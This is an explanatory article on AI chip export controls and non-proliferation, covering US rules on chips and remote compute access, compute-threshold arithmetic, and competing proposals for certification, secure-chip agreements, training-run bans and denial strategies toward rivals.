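# Trade restrictions on AI chips, software and services as a tool of international non-proliferation

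## What is traded and how states restrict it

Trade restrictions on artificial intelligence are laws that limit who may buy, rent or sell the machinery, chips, computing services and trained models on which AI depends. Governments have long used laws of this kind for the non-proliferation of nuclear, chemical and missile technology, which means preventing dangerous capabilities, or the inputs needed to build them, from spreading to more states or groups. In October 2022 the United States extended this approach to AI by restricting sales to China of advanced AI chips, the processors built to train or run large AI models in data centres. Governments and researchers have since also examined rented computing power, finished models and imports of AI services.

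Arguments for restricting AI address different dangers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls on civilian and dual-use goods, argued in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that China wants advanced chips to build AI that would help it surpass the US military. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, worries about misuse by anyone, including malicious actors who use AI to make cyber-weapons or even biological weapons. Much of the later disagreement stems from this difference between concern about a country and concern about a capability.

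### From chipmaking machine to paying user

Take a chatbot that an American developer trains and runs in a Malaysian data centre and sells by subscription to a bank in Brazil.

The supply chain begins with the machines that make chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns. The American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists four other large equipment suppliers: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The United States, Europe and Japan together account for 89 per cent of the value added in this industry. If ASML wants to ship a machine to a chip plant in Taiwan, the Dutch government can refuse a licence, and in some cases the American government can also block the sale.

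Nvidia designs its chips in California and sends the designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which makes most of the world's leading AI chips. Sending a design to Taiwan is an export of technology, even before any goods are shipped. Outside China, only Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States run plants of a comparable generation. The chips also need stacks of very fast memory, nearly all of which comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. American designs dominate the output of these plants. According to the American Action Forum, Nvidia chips accounted for 67 per cent of global AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, Google's for 18 per cent and Amazon's for 11 per cent, while China's Huawei had a small but growing share. These figures group capacity by chip designer, so they measure dependence on American designs, not where the machines are.

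The chips then go into servers, which are shipped to Malaysia. Export law suits this crossing best because it involves a physical shipment with a customs form and an address. Since 19 November 2026, the shipment has needed a US licence unless the recipient or end user is a qualifying company headquartered in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Malaysia can also set rules. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

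Remote access is the use of chips in another country over a network, usually by renting them from a data centre. Our developer does this from California, and a Chinese company could rent the next row of servers in the same way without any chips entering China. BIS (2026) presented its November rule as a way to stop companies getting round the existing restrictions like this. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that covered chips are bound for a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The operator of chips already in place must also get authorisation before it starts serving such a company above the limit, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

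Training turns this computing into model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The weights are just a file, and anyone who has it can run the model. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes how the November 2026 rule removed an American control on exporting certain weights. The Brazilian bank never receives the weights; it sends questions to the model and gets answers. The US government could forbid the developer to serve the bank, and in 2026 it did restrict foreign access to two models from the American developer Anthropic. The Brazilian government could also forbid the bank to buy the service.

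The number of suppliers grows along the AI supply chain. One company makes the lithography machines and three make nearly all the memory, but many operators can rent out chips, and anyone who has the weights can copy them. Belfield compares this with the nuclear trade. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of states that coordinate their nuclear export rules, controls dual-use goods that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. The comparison helps estimate how many governments must agree for a restriction to hold. For advanced chips, these are roughly the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. The comparison is less useful for estimating how long a determined country would need to reproduce a step itself.

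Most restrictions target compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models, partly because few firms make the hardware. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) lists three properties that distinguish compute from data, algorithms or finished models: large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, sellers can deny chips to a buyer, and operations can be counted. He also thinks the period when so few firms make the hardware is ending. Belfield makes his case conditional on AI progress continuing to depend on ever more compute. Big algorithmic improvements, or methods for training across many scattered sites, would weaken it.

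### Licences, re-exports and the reach of American law

An export control is a law that forbids sending listed goods, software, technology or services abroad without a licence, which is the government's permission for a transaction. The main US statute for AI is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It covers dual-use items, which are civilian products that also have military, terrorist or law-enforcement uses (Cremean 2025, *AI Export Controls*). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of these items. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. BIS also publishes how it will treat applications. It may apply a presumption of denial, which means applicants should expect refusal, or case-by-case review, in which officials weigh each application on its merits. A government can therefore tighten or loosen a control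 considerably without changing the list of controlled items.

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines "export" to include releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, known as a deemed export. Under BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport*, a re-export is a shipment of an item subject to American rules from one foreign country to another. If the Malaysian operator sold its used servers to a firm in China, it would need American permission for the re-export even though nobody in the deal was American. Selling without permission would be diversion, which means passing a lawfully exported item to a forbidden user or country.

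In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS began reviewing exports of Nvidia's H200 chip from the United States to China case by case, but kept the presumption of denial for re-exports. The policy is therefore much stricter for a chip shipped to China from Kuala Lumpur than for the same chip shipped from California.

American export law can bind a Malaysian company. BIS's *Part 734*, the chapter of the export regulations that defines their reach, covers all items of US origin wherever they are. It also covers foreign-made goods if controlled American content makes up more than 25 per cent of their value, or more than 10 per cent for a short list of embargoed destinations. For certain chipmaking machines bound for China there is no minimum, so a single American chip inside can be enough to bring a machine under the rules.

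The widest claim rests on the foreign direct product rule, which lets the United States control goods that foreigners make abroad using American technology, even if the goods contain no American parts. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* has several versions of it, and the one for advanced computing has three parts:

1. The chip must be the direct product of specified US technology or software, or come from a plant where some essential piece of equipment (testing equipment counts) is itself such a product.
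2. The chip must fall in one of the listed classes of advanced chips and computers.
3. The seller must have knowledge that the chip is going to a listed country, or to a company with its headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever that company takes delivery.

If all three conditions hold, the chip is subject to American rules, and the seller must check whether it needs a licence. Because so much chipmaking equipment is American, most advanced chips meet the first condition. The rule does not involve American inspections in Taiwan, and presumably works as well as it does because TSMC needs American tools and customers.

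Country controls can miss a dangerous buyer in a permitted country. The Entity List therefore names particular organisations, and exporters need a licence to send them the items specified in their entries. Some entries also carry their own foreign direct product rule. According to Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*, BIS first wrote such a rule for Huawei and in 2022 applied one to Chinese organisations that it linked to advanced computing and weapons of mass destruction. Under these rules, a foreign-made chip can fall under American control merely because it will go into a component that a listed organisation has ordered. A listed organisation can still try to buy under another name, and the American Action Forum counts subsidiaries and intermediary companies among the standard ways round the controls.

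An import ban is a law that forbids bringing in, selling or using products or services from named countries or suppliers. It deprives the seller of customers and revenue but not of equipment, so as a non-proliferation tool it can only put pressure on a foreign developer or make its next model harder to fund. Import bans can also support export controls. In the November 2026 rule, the Commerce Department named import restrictions and Entity List designations as possible responses to countries that tolerate evasion.

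### How the rules measure a chip

A control on powerful chips needs a definition of powerful. The American one is total processing performance (TPP), which BIS set out in its 2023 rule:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps a second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, as manufacturers do, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the datasheet speed. Bit length is the number of bits in the longest number being multiplied. For a chip with several processing units, the results for each unit are added up.

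Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The rule counts "dense" operations, as the 989 trillion figure does. Sales material often gives a "sparse" figure twice as high, which holds only for calculations where the chip can skip many zeros. At 8 bits the H100 does about twice as many operations a second, so its TPP is about the same and using shorter numbers does not bring it under the limit.

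The 2023 rule set its main threshold at a TPP of 4,800, equal to 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. BIS added a second test, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. This test covers smaller chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density is high, because a buyer could otherwise make up the difference by ordering more of them. TPP leaves out memory speed, which matters a great deal when a model is answering users. The January 2026 rule therefore limits case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 meets both conditions.

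Compute can be stated in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply it. One H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the November 2026 limit of 12 million TPP for data centres serving Chinese companies is about 758 H100-equivalents. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, puts it at about 750.

These are measures of speed. The size of a training run is the total number of operations it performs, counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. If 758 H100s run at 40 per cent of their peak, an assumed but reasonable rate, they perform about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP a day. Belfield's figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take these chips a little over two years. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the size he treated as the frontier in 2024, would take more than ten years. The limit therefore allows ordinary business use but makes frontier training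 at one site barely practical. It constrains a company less if the company spreads its work over several unconnected data centres, or wants to run models rather than train them. Belfield thought a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP possible by 2030, which would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents.

### Non-proliferation, protectionism or sanctions

States can use the same legal tools for non-proliferation, protectionism or sanctions. A restriction is a non-proliferation measure if it aims to keep a dangerous capability from spreading and its terms fit that aim, meaning that it covers the items that matter for the capability and spares buyers who pose no risk or who accept safeguards. Protectionism favours domestic firms over foreign ones. Sanctions punish or press a particular state, company or person for what it has done. In the United States, a separate office in the Treasury runs them, using asset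 freezes and bans on dealing. A helpful test is what would get the restriction lifted: safeguards, a domestic industry that no longer needs help, or a change of conduct.

Actual measures often combine non-proliferation with other aims. The January 2026 rule on the H200 includes non-proliferation terms, requiring the Chinese recipient to screen its customers and block unauthorised remote access, and keeping the bans on military uses. But the exporter must also certify that no American customer will wait longer for chips, that the order will not divert foundry capacity from American users, and that shipments to China will not exceed half the volume sold in the United States. President Trump had announced the sales in December 2025 in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the government, according to JD Supra, and Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for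 China* (2026) notes a parallel rise in tariffs on chips at the same performance thresholds. For other chips above the general threshold, BIS kept its presumption of denial towards the arms-embargoed countries. Washington drew up that group for foreign policy reasons, so the controls also somewhat resemble sanctions.

BIS cites the 2018 Act for the principle that national security itself requires the country to keep its lead in science, technology and manufacturing. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the H200 decision in a BIS statement by arguing that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

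A restriction with mixed motives can still be useful, because a country cannot train models on chips it does not receive. The motive matters more for how the excluded country responds. That country can meet a safety condition, but it can do nothing to satisfy a restriction whose real aim is market share.

### The three positions

Supporters of conditional market access, such as Belfield, would let countries that join an agreement and meet its common safety standard trade freely with one another, and would restrict trade with other countries until they joined. Supporters of denial would keep the best chips from rivals, above all China, whatever safety rules those rivals adopt. Opponents of restrictions argue that the controls cause little delay and lose the countries that impose them sales, allies or influence. Cremean, for instance, finds limited benefits in the existing controls on AI hardware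 and expects many controls on software to fail.

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as who should write the safety standard. Much of it can be tested against evidence, including how much computing power the chip controls have withheld, whether anyone can track a chip after its sale, and whether controlling hardware still matters much if model weights can leave the country as a file. Evidence also bears on whether losing foreign customers would sway a developer outside the agreement, and whether earlier treaties with trade clauses brought in reluctant states. The hardest question is whether a country cut off from chips will negotiate or build its own.

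## The case for trading only with states that meet common safety rules

Supporters of conditional market access argue that a government can license every AI developer on its territory and still leave its citizens open to harm from models trained abroad. Users can reach those models over the internet, thieves can copy their weights, and someone could design a pathogen with AI in one country and release it in another. Strict rules also cost money, and developers can avoid them by moving to a country that has none. Belfield calls such a country a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven, and doubts that states with safety rules would keep selling it the chips it needs to undercut them.

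An ordinary treaty on AI safety would struggle to attract members, because safer AI abroad benefits every state, including those that never sign. Each government is tempted to stay outside and leave the work to others. Members can, however, withhold trade from a particular country, so making access to chips or customers depend on joining would give governments a reason to join.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

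*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that states set up an International AI Organization (IAIO). The IAIO would certify countries and leave the regulation of individual companies to them. Before certifying a country, it would check that the country's laws contain the common standards and that its authorities can enforce them. The proposal is modelled on the international bodies for aviation, shipping and preventing money laundering.

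Under the IAIO scheme, only the national regulator has to see inside AI companies, and it can act quickly when one breaks a rule. If companies were certified directly, governments with leading AI developers would worry about foreign inspectors learning those companies' secrets. But the scheme requires members to trust foreign regulators to be strict with their own national champions. Trager and colleagues expect some states to want to check for themselves, but warn that demanding access to foreign companies would be controversial and could make the certificate less attractive.

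In outline, the proposed standards would require a certified country to run three kinds of licence. The first would cover each training run above a set size, for example 10²⁴ FLOP, with the threshold adjusted as algorithms improve. Before the run, the developer would tell the regulator about its data, hardware and training method. The second would cover companies that train with large amounts of compute, and would depend on their security and past compliance. The third would cover data centres with more than about 1,000 data-centre chips. Their operators would have to account for every such chip they bought, protect models against theft, report customers who train frontier models, and turn away unlicensed developers.

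The proposal covers only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues leave out systems that governments build directly for military or intelligence use, because they expect agreement on those to come more slowly. This is a gap for anyone who shares BIS's reason for the chip controls, since a certified China could in principle buy chips for licensed civilian work while its armed forces developed AI outside the scheme.

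Members would enforce the standards through trade. A member would import AI products only if every country in their supply chain held a certificate. If Brazil had joined and Malaysia had no certificate, the Brazilian bank in the earlier example could not buy the American chatbot trained in Malaysia, even if the United States were certified. Members would also refuse to sell chips, models and other AI inputs to uncertified countries, and would agree not to undercut one another's refusals. Brazil makes no leading AI chips, so it could contribute little through an export bar alone, but the import bar would let any country with a sizeable market put pressure on outsiders.

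Trade penalties often fail because they are expensive for the state that imposes them. Suppose an agreement has ten members, a country outside it sells cheap AI services without any safety rules, and refusing those services costs each member 1 unit of trade. If all ten refuse, the outsider gives in, which is worth 3 units to each member. But a single member that keeps buying saves its 1 unit and hardly weakens the pressure. Every member has this same incentive, so all ten keep buying, and each ends up 2 units worse off than if they had all refused.

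Trager and colleagues would change this calculation by requiring countries to write the import and export bars into their own laws to get or keep a certificate. A member that went on buying from the outsider would risk its certificate, and with it free trade in AI with the other nine. If that trade is worth 20 units, no member would give it up to save 1. Members would enforce the bars by default, and would have to organise to change the rules if they wanted to avoid doing so. The difficulty of collective action would therefore help to keep the agreement in place, though Trager and colleagues claim only that this reverses the usual logic "to some extent".

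The caution is justified, because the threat of exclusion is weaker when the members' combined market is smaller. If countries accounting for 15 of those 20 units left, the remaining members would have much less to lose by leaving too, and some would want to follow their main customers. Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a few key markets could set off such a cascade. The agreement might then collapse or shrink to a weaker version in which states are only asked to write the trade bars into law. The strict version would also need more political will at the start, although founders could introduce the requirement later. The IAIO would also have to be willing to withdraw certificates, and it is easier to imagine it doing so to Malaysia or Brazil than to the United States or China, whose markets would give the certificate much of its value.

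### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's design restricts exports of chips but not imports. An International AI Agency (IAIA) would write safeguards for frontier AI and inspect countries' compliance with them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. The agency and the agreement are modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country that failed an inspection could try again, and members would resume sales once it complied.

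This agreement is easier to start than one that needs most of the world's large markets, because only the countries that control the chip supply chain have to take an active part. Belfield and his co-authors estimated that it would cover less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and about 1 in 400,000 of all chips, so trade in ordinary electronics would continue. Belfield expects a refusal to sell these chips to hurt a country quickly, because advanced chips go out of date within years or even months, and a country cannot stockpile enough of them to stay at the frontier.

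He describes four phases:

1. Governments give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its owners in a registry.
2. Suppliers keep a record of who is responsible for each chip, and auditors make random checks for diversion.
3. Manufacturers build in security features, for example to confirm a chip's location.
4. Members withhold advanced chips from countries that do not take part in the IAIA.

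Only phase 4 makes trade conditional on safety. The earlier phases would strengthen existing export controls whatever governments decided later, and Belfield recommends them partly because they keep the option of conditional trade open. A government that only wanted to deny chips to China could stop after phase 3, which would leave a stronger embargo that no state could end by meeting safety rules.

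The inspections would also expand in stages. The agency would first compare developers' published safety policies with their actions and with independent testers' findings, and later visit data centres. To protect trade secrets, inspectors might check only randomly chosen racks in the largest clusters for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment. Belfield thinks building these institutions could take years or decades.

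He admits three risks. The first is that refusing a country chips gives it reason to smuggle them, find training methods that need fewer, and build its own chip industry. He answers that current export controls create the same incentives, and that most assessments as of September 2024 found that little diversion was occurring and that a Chinese supply chain was years away.

He also concedes that the agreement could look arrogant and unfair, because it allows some countries a dangerous capability and denies it to others. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many advanced chips but had no effective regulation of frontier AI when he wrote, might resent limits on their access.

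The remaining risk is tension with China. Belfield replies that the export controls cut China off from advanced chips completely, while his agreement would offer a path back in exchange for verified assurances. This reply is weaker now that BIS's January 2026 policy on the H200 gives China a possible route to some advanced chips without joining any agreement. Belfield also expects the IAIA to consist of American allies without China, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to the chip controls, and Western fears of espionage. Such an agency could offer China a path back only if it were willing to inspect non-members.

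### A treaty to stop the largest training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more drastic step, halting AI development everywhere, possibly for decades, while people go on using existing models. Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They believe that developers are not on track to make it safe, and that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. They think a certificate would not help, because no regulator or standards body knows how to make superintelligence safe.

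Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring a licence at the size where this ban would begin. Belfield's figure for GPT-4 is twenty times that threshold. Developers could keep training existing models, but only with up to 10²³ FLOP.

To police these limits, members would keep every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that this many chips could complete a run of 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years for 10²⁴. The American limit of November 2026 on data centres serving Chinese companies is nearly fifty times the members' threshold for clusters.

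The agreement's technical body would track sales of AI chips between members, with a presumption of approval. Chipmaking equipment would get no such presumption, even between members. Each sale would need a consensus of the Executive Council, which at first would consist of the United States and China. The council would consider the risk that the buyer might divert the equipment or leave the agreement. Non-members could expect to be refused both AI chips and chipmaking equipment. They would also need authorisation to buy other chips made with 28-nanometre or finer processes, which date from around 2011. These rules would cover far more of the market than the tiny fraction Belfield describes.

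Scher and colleagues treat chipmaking equipment more strictly than AI chips because the chips are typically useful for a few years, while a chip plant can keep producing new ones for many years. They particularly fear that a country might join the agreement, buy the machines, build up an industry and then withdraw. Requiring consensus reduces that risk, but it would also let Beijing veto a lithography machine for a plant in Arizona, just as Washington could veto one for a plant in Shanghai.

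The draft would still let non-members rent chips in member countries, because inspectors would be watching how customers used them. Scher and colleagues note that members could later ban such rentals, or cut off non-members' access to models. They worry more than Belfield about evasion. They estimate that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025.

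Better algorithms would also weaken the trade restrictions over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and a non-member could build it with a hundredth of the chips. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms, though they admit that restricting such research is normally a bad idea. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a related "Compute Pause Button" that combines export controls with chip tracking and limits built into the hardware. They expect algorithmic progress to make any fixed threshold obsolete, and would let regulators revise it quickly using broad tests of what models can do.

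Trade access is a smaller part of this design than of the others. Scher and colleagues count it as an incentive, because members may make and own AI chips without other states intervening. But they also provide for sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes against anyone, member or not, who tries to build superintelligence. They acknowledge that no government is ready to sign such an agreement today.

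### How the designs differ

| | IAIO certification (2023) | Secure Chips Agreement (2024) | MIRI draft agreement (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets standards | The IAIO, working with national regulators | The IAIA | A technical body, with a veto for each Executive Council member |
| Who certifies | The IAIO certifies countries; national regulators check companies | The IAIA, through monitoring and later inspections | No certificate: inspectors monitor declared sites, and the US and China also verify independently |
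| What members withhold from non-members | AI chips, models and other AI inputs | Large quantities of the most advanced AI chips | AI chips and chipmaking equipment; other advanced chips unless authorised |
| What members refuse at import | AI products with an uncertified country in their supply chain | Nothing | Nothing under the chip-trade rules, though sanctions are possible |
| How a state gets in | It adopts the standards, shows it can enforce them and, in the strict version, adopts the trade bars | It applies the agency's safeguards and proves compliance | It accepts the training limits, declares its larger chip clusters and admits inspectors |
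| What happens on withdrawal | It loses its certificate and free trade in AI | It can no longer buy the most advanced chips in quantity | It gives 12 months' notice, then hands over or disables its larger clusters and its chipmaking equipment |

Each proposal's rules on withdrawal depend on what it is meant to prevent. If the concern is lax regulation, cutting off future trade with a departing state may be enough, because its chips will age and its customers will leave. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, so they would not let a departing state keep the means to build one.

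### A country that hosts data centres

A hypothetical mid-sized country has 50,000 H100-equivalents in its commercial data centres. The chips are worth about $1.6 billion at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give. Foreign developers rent nearly all of them, and no local company can build a frontier model.

This country has a strong reason to join under IAIO certification, because its certificate affects its tenants' sales as well as its own. If it stays outside, members will refuse any model that an American or European company trains there, since the supply chain includes an uncertified country, and those companies will move their work elsewhere. If it joins, it keeps those companies and its supply of new chips. It has no frontier developers to regulate, but it must license its data centres. The IAIO could do the technical monitoring, so the country would not need to build and maintain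 an expert agency, though it would still have to punish violations itself.

A host country that joins would mainly lose income from tenants it has to turn away. If unlicensed developers from a country outside the agreement rent 30 per cent of the chips it hosts, it gives up that income and, in the strict version, must also stop importing AI products from their country. If they rent 70 per cent, it might do better to stay outside and accept older chips. The scheme is therefore most attractive to hosts that already depend on members for business, and less attractive to those that serve the countries members most need to influence.

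The Secure Chips Agreement would not stop anyone from buying services that run on the host country's existing chips, so the pressure to join would build more slowly. If the country normally replaces a quarter of its chips each year, half will be overdue for replacement after it has spent two years refusing to join. It can avoid this by joining, but it would then have to regulate large training runs, keep records of its chips and eventually let inspectors in.

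Scher and colleagues' draft would require much more of the country. If the 50,000 chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they could complete a forbidden training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 14 hours, so occasional inspections would be useless. The country would have to accept continuous monitoring, update its register of clusters every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. Its tenants could serve customers with existing models but could no longer train large new ones. If the country withdrew, it would have to give up or disable almost all of its $1.6 billion of chips. But every other member would face the same training ban, so the country would not fall behind competitors inside the agreement.

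### Whether chip suppliers should decide

A serious objection to all these proposals is that the countries that make chips would have great power over the rules for everyone else. They are few, mostly rich, and nearly all American allies. AI affects people everywhere, yet a government in Africa or Latin America could have to choose between accepting rules it had no part in writing and losing the hardware its economy needs. Belfield observes that critics make much the same complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

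Trager and colleagues give the fullest reply. They agree that every country has a stake in AI governance and that many currently have little say. The IAIO's board would include countries with and without frontier AI, as well as technical experts and civil society. They also want the IAIO or a separate body to share safe AI technology, and see the monitoring service as a way for poorer countries to take part. But they think powerful states may refuse to join without extra influence. One option is to reserve seats for whichever countries have the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology, so that representation changes as capabilities spread. This could keep the leading states in the organization, but it could also give other countries a reason to build frontier AI, since doing so would earn them a seat.

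Belfield does not answer the charge of hierarchy separately. His general defence is that the chip controls already affect the whole world and have support from both American parties, so critics should compare his agreement with those controls rather than with free trade. A country that can get chips by meeting a published safety standard is better off than one that depends on changing US foreign policy, so the comparison helps his case, but it does not settle who should write the standard.

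The proposal by Scher and colleagues concentrates power most openly. The United States and China could amend the agreement if both agreed, while other members could only make recommendations. Scher and colleagues argue that no such agreement can work without both countries, and that a small council can respond quickly to new developments. The council could expand, and they expect other governments to join willingly once they understand the danger. The arrangement could be uncomfortable for Taiwan, the main producer of AI chips. Because its status is disputed, Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections without being a formal member.

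Even with broader representation, outsiders would still be unsure whether complying will get them any chips. Trager and colleagues say in a footnote that certification would probably be necessary for buying AI inputs but not sufficient, because other considerations appear to shape current export restrictions. A country could therefore adopt the standards, pay for the regulators, pass its assessment and still be refused for geopolitical reasons. Suppliers could remove that doubt by committing in advance to sell to any country that qualifies, but they could then no longer use chip exports as a tool of ordinary foreign policy.

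## The case for denying chips to rivals

Supporters of denial do not want to wait years or decades for a treaty and its institutions, because a rival government could buy millions of chips in that time. The few governments that control the supply chain can refuse licences now, under existing laws. They do not need the other country's consent or its agreement on what safe AI is.

Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, gave the official version of this view in a speech in September 2022. The United States had previously aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in chips. Sullivan said it should now keep "as large of a lead as possible". The first controls on AI chips came three weeks later.

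### Why a lead in chips might last

Governments can count chips and stop them at a border, and few other plants can supply a buyer who has been refused. Stockpiling helps only for a while. Khan and Mann (2020), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued in *AI Chips* that older chips use so much more electricity for the same work that training advanced models on them soon becomes unaffordable.

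A hypothetical example shows how large a lead chip restrictions could give. Countries A and B each start with one million H100-equivalents. A doubles its stock every year, while B can't buy any abroad and makes 200,000 a year at home. After three years, A has 8 million and B has 1.6 million. A passed 1.6 million about eight months after the start, so B is a little over two years behind. If B also smuggles in 500,000 a year, it has 3.1 million and is about 16 months behind. The lead therefore depends on how much smuggling the controls prevent and how slowly B's own chip industry grows.

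The October 2022 controls reach well beyond finished chips because China could otherwise have bought the equipment and made the missing chips itself. In *Choking Off China's Access to the Future of AI*, Allen (2022) of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described four levels of control. The rules cut China off from the best AI chips, American chip-design software, American chipmaking machines, and American parts for building such machines.

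Compute also limits how widely a country can use its AI models. Heim (2025), of the research organisation RAND, argues in *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* that even if Chinese models come close to American ones in quality, the country with more chips can serve more users and run more AI agents. This partly answers critics who cite good Chinese models as proof that the controls have failed.

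Supporters also expect a chip shortage to limit misuse, and sooner than a safety standard could. A government without enough chips to train a frontier model cannot use one of its own to plan cyber-attacks, and nobody has to inspect its laboratories to prevent this. But the shortage affects Chinese hospitals as well as weapons laboratories.

### Terrorists and rival states

The best-known non-proliferation argument for controlling chips is more about terrorists than China. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argues that AI could soon let a small group do damage that once took a state, for example by helping it make a biological weapon. States can deter one another by threatening retaliation, but terrorists may have no territory to threaten and may not fear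 death. The remaining option is to keep the means out of their hands, as governments already try to do with fissile material and the ingredients of chemical weapons.

Hendrycks and colleagues would first have governments track the location of every high-end AI chip. Sellers would record their customers and report resales, and officials would inspect sites to check that the chips were still there. Developers would also protect model weights from theft, build safeguards into their models, and check the identity of customers who wanted help with dangerous biology.

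The comparison with fissile material works well for production, since only a few plants can enrich uranium or make advanced chips, but less well for quantities. Physics fixes the amount of uranium a bomb needs, while the computing needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training one, and a single server with eight good chips can run some very large open-weight models, which anyone can download. No licensing system will reliably keep eight chips from a determined group, so against terrorists, protecting model weights and building safeguards into models probably matters more than controlling chips.

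Hendrycks and colleagues rely mainly on deterrence in dealing with rival states. They expect a state to sabotage a rival's AI project, by cyber-attack or even by bombing data centres, if it sees that rival close to dominating the world through AI. They think fear of sabotage will restrain both sides, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They also believe that Washington and Beijing share an interest in keeping AI from terrorists, as Washington and Moscow did with nuclear weapons. Their paper is therefore hard to cite in support of seeking the largest possible lead over China, because a decisive lead would be dangerous if they are right about sabotage.

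### From October 2022 to the AI Diffusion Rule

Before 2022, American controls on chips largely followed the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about forty states coordinate their lists of dual-use goods. A timeline by SEMI (2026), the chip industry's trade association, shows six rounds of new American rules between October 2022 and January 2025.

The October 2022 rules covered a chip only if it was fast and could exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers versions with slower links. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and added a test of performance density. It also extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate, and to other countries. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 countries covered before November 2026. BIS said the purpose was to limit China's ability to buy advanced AI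 chips and to make chips critical for military advantage.

Controls on chipmaking equipment needed allied help, because a Chinese plant that could not buy an American machine might buy a Japanese or Dutch one. In 2023 Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment, and the Netherlands did so for ASML's more advanced deep-ultraviolet machines, which are a generation older than its extreme-ultraviolet ones. BIS tightened the American rules in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). In December 2024 it added controls on the fast memory that AI chips need and two more foreign direct product rules. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* lists two aims for that round: to delay China's development of advanced AI, and to impair its attempt to build its own chip industry, an aim that would remain even if China made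 its AI safer.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued its last and widest scheme, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on which of three tiers the country was in. The top tier, the United States and 18 close partners, could buy chips with few limits. The bottom tier, Macau and the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, could expect refusal. Every other country was in the middle tier and had a quota.

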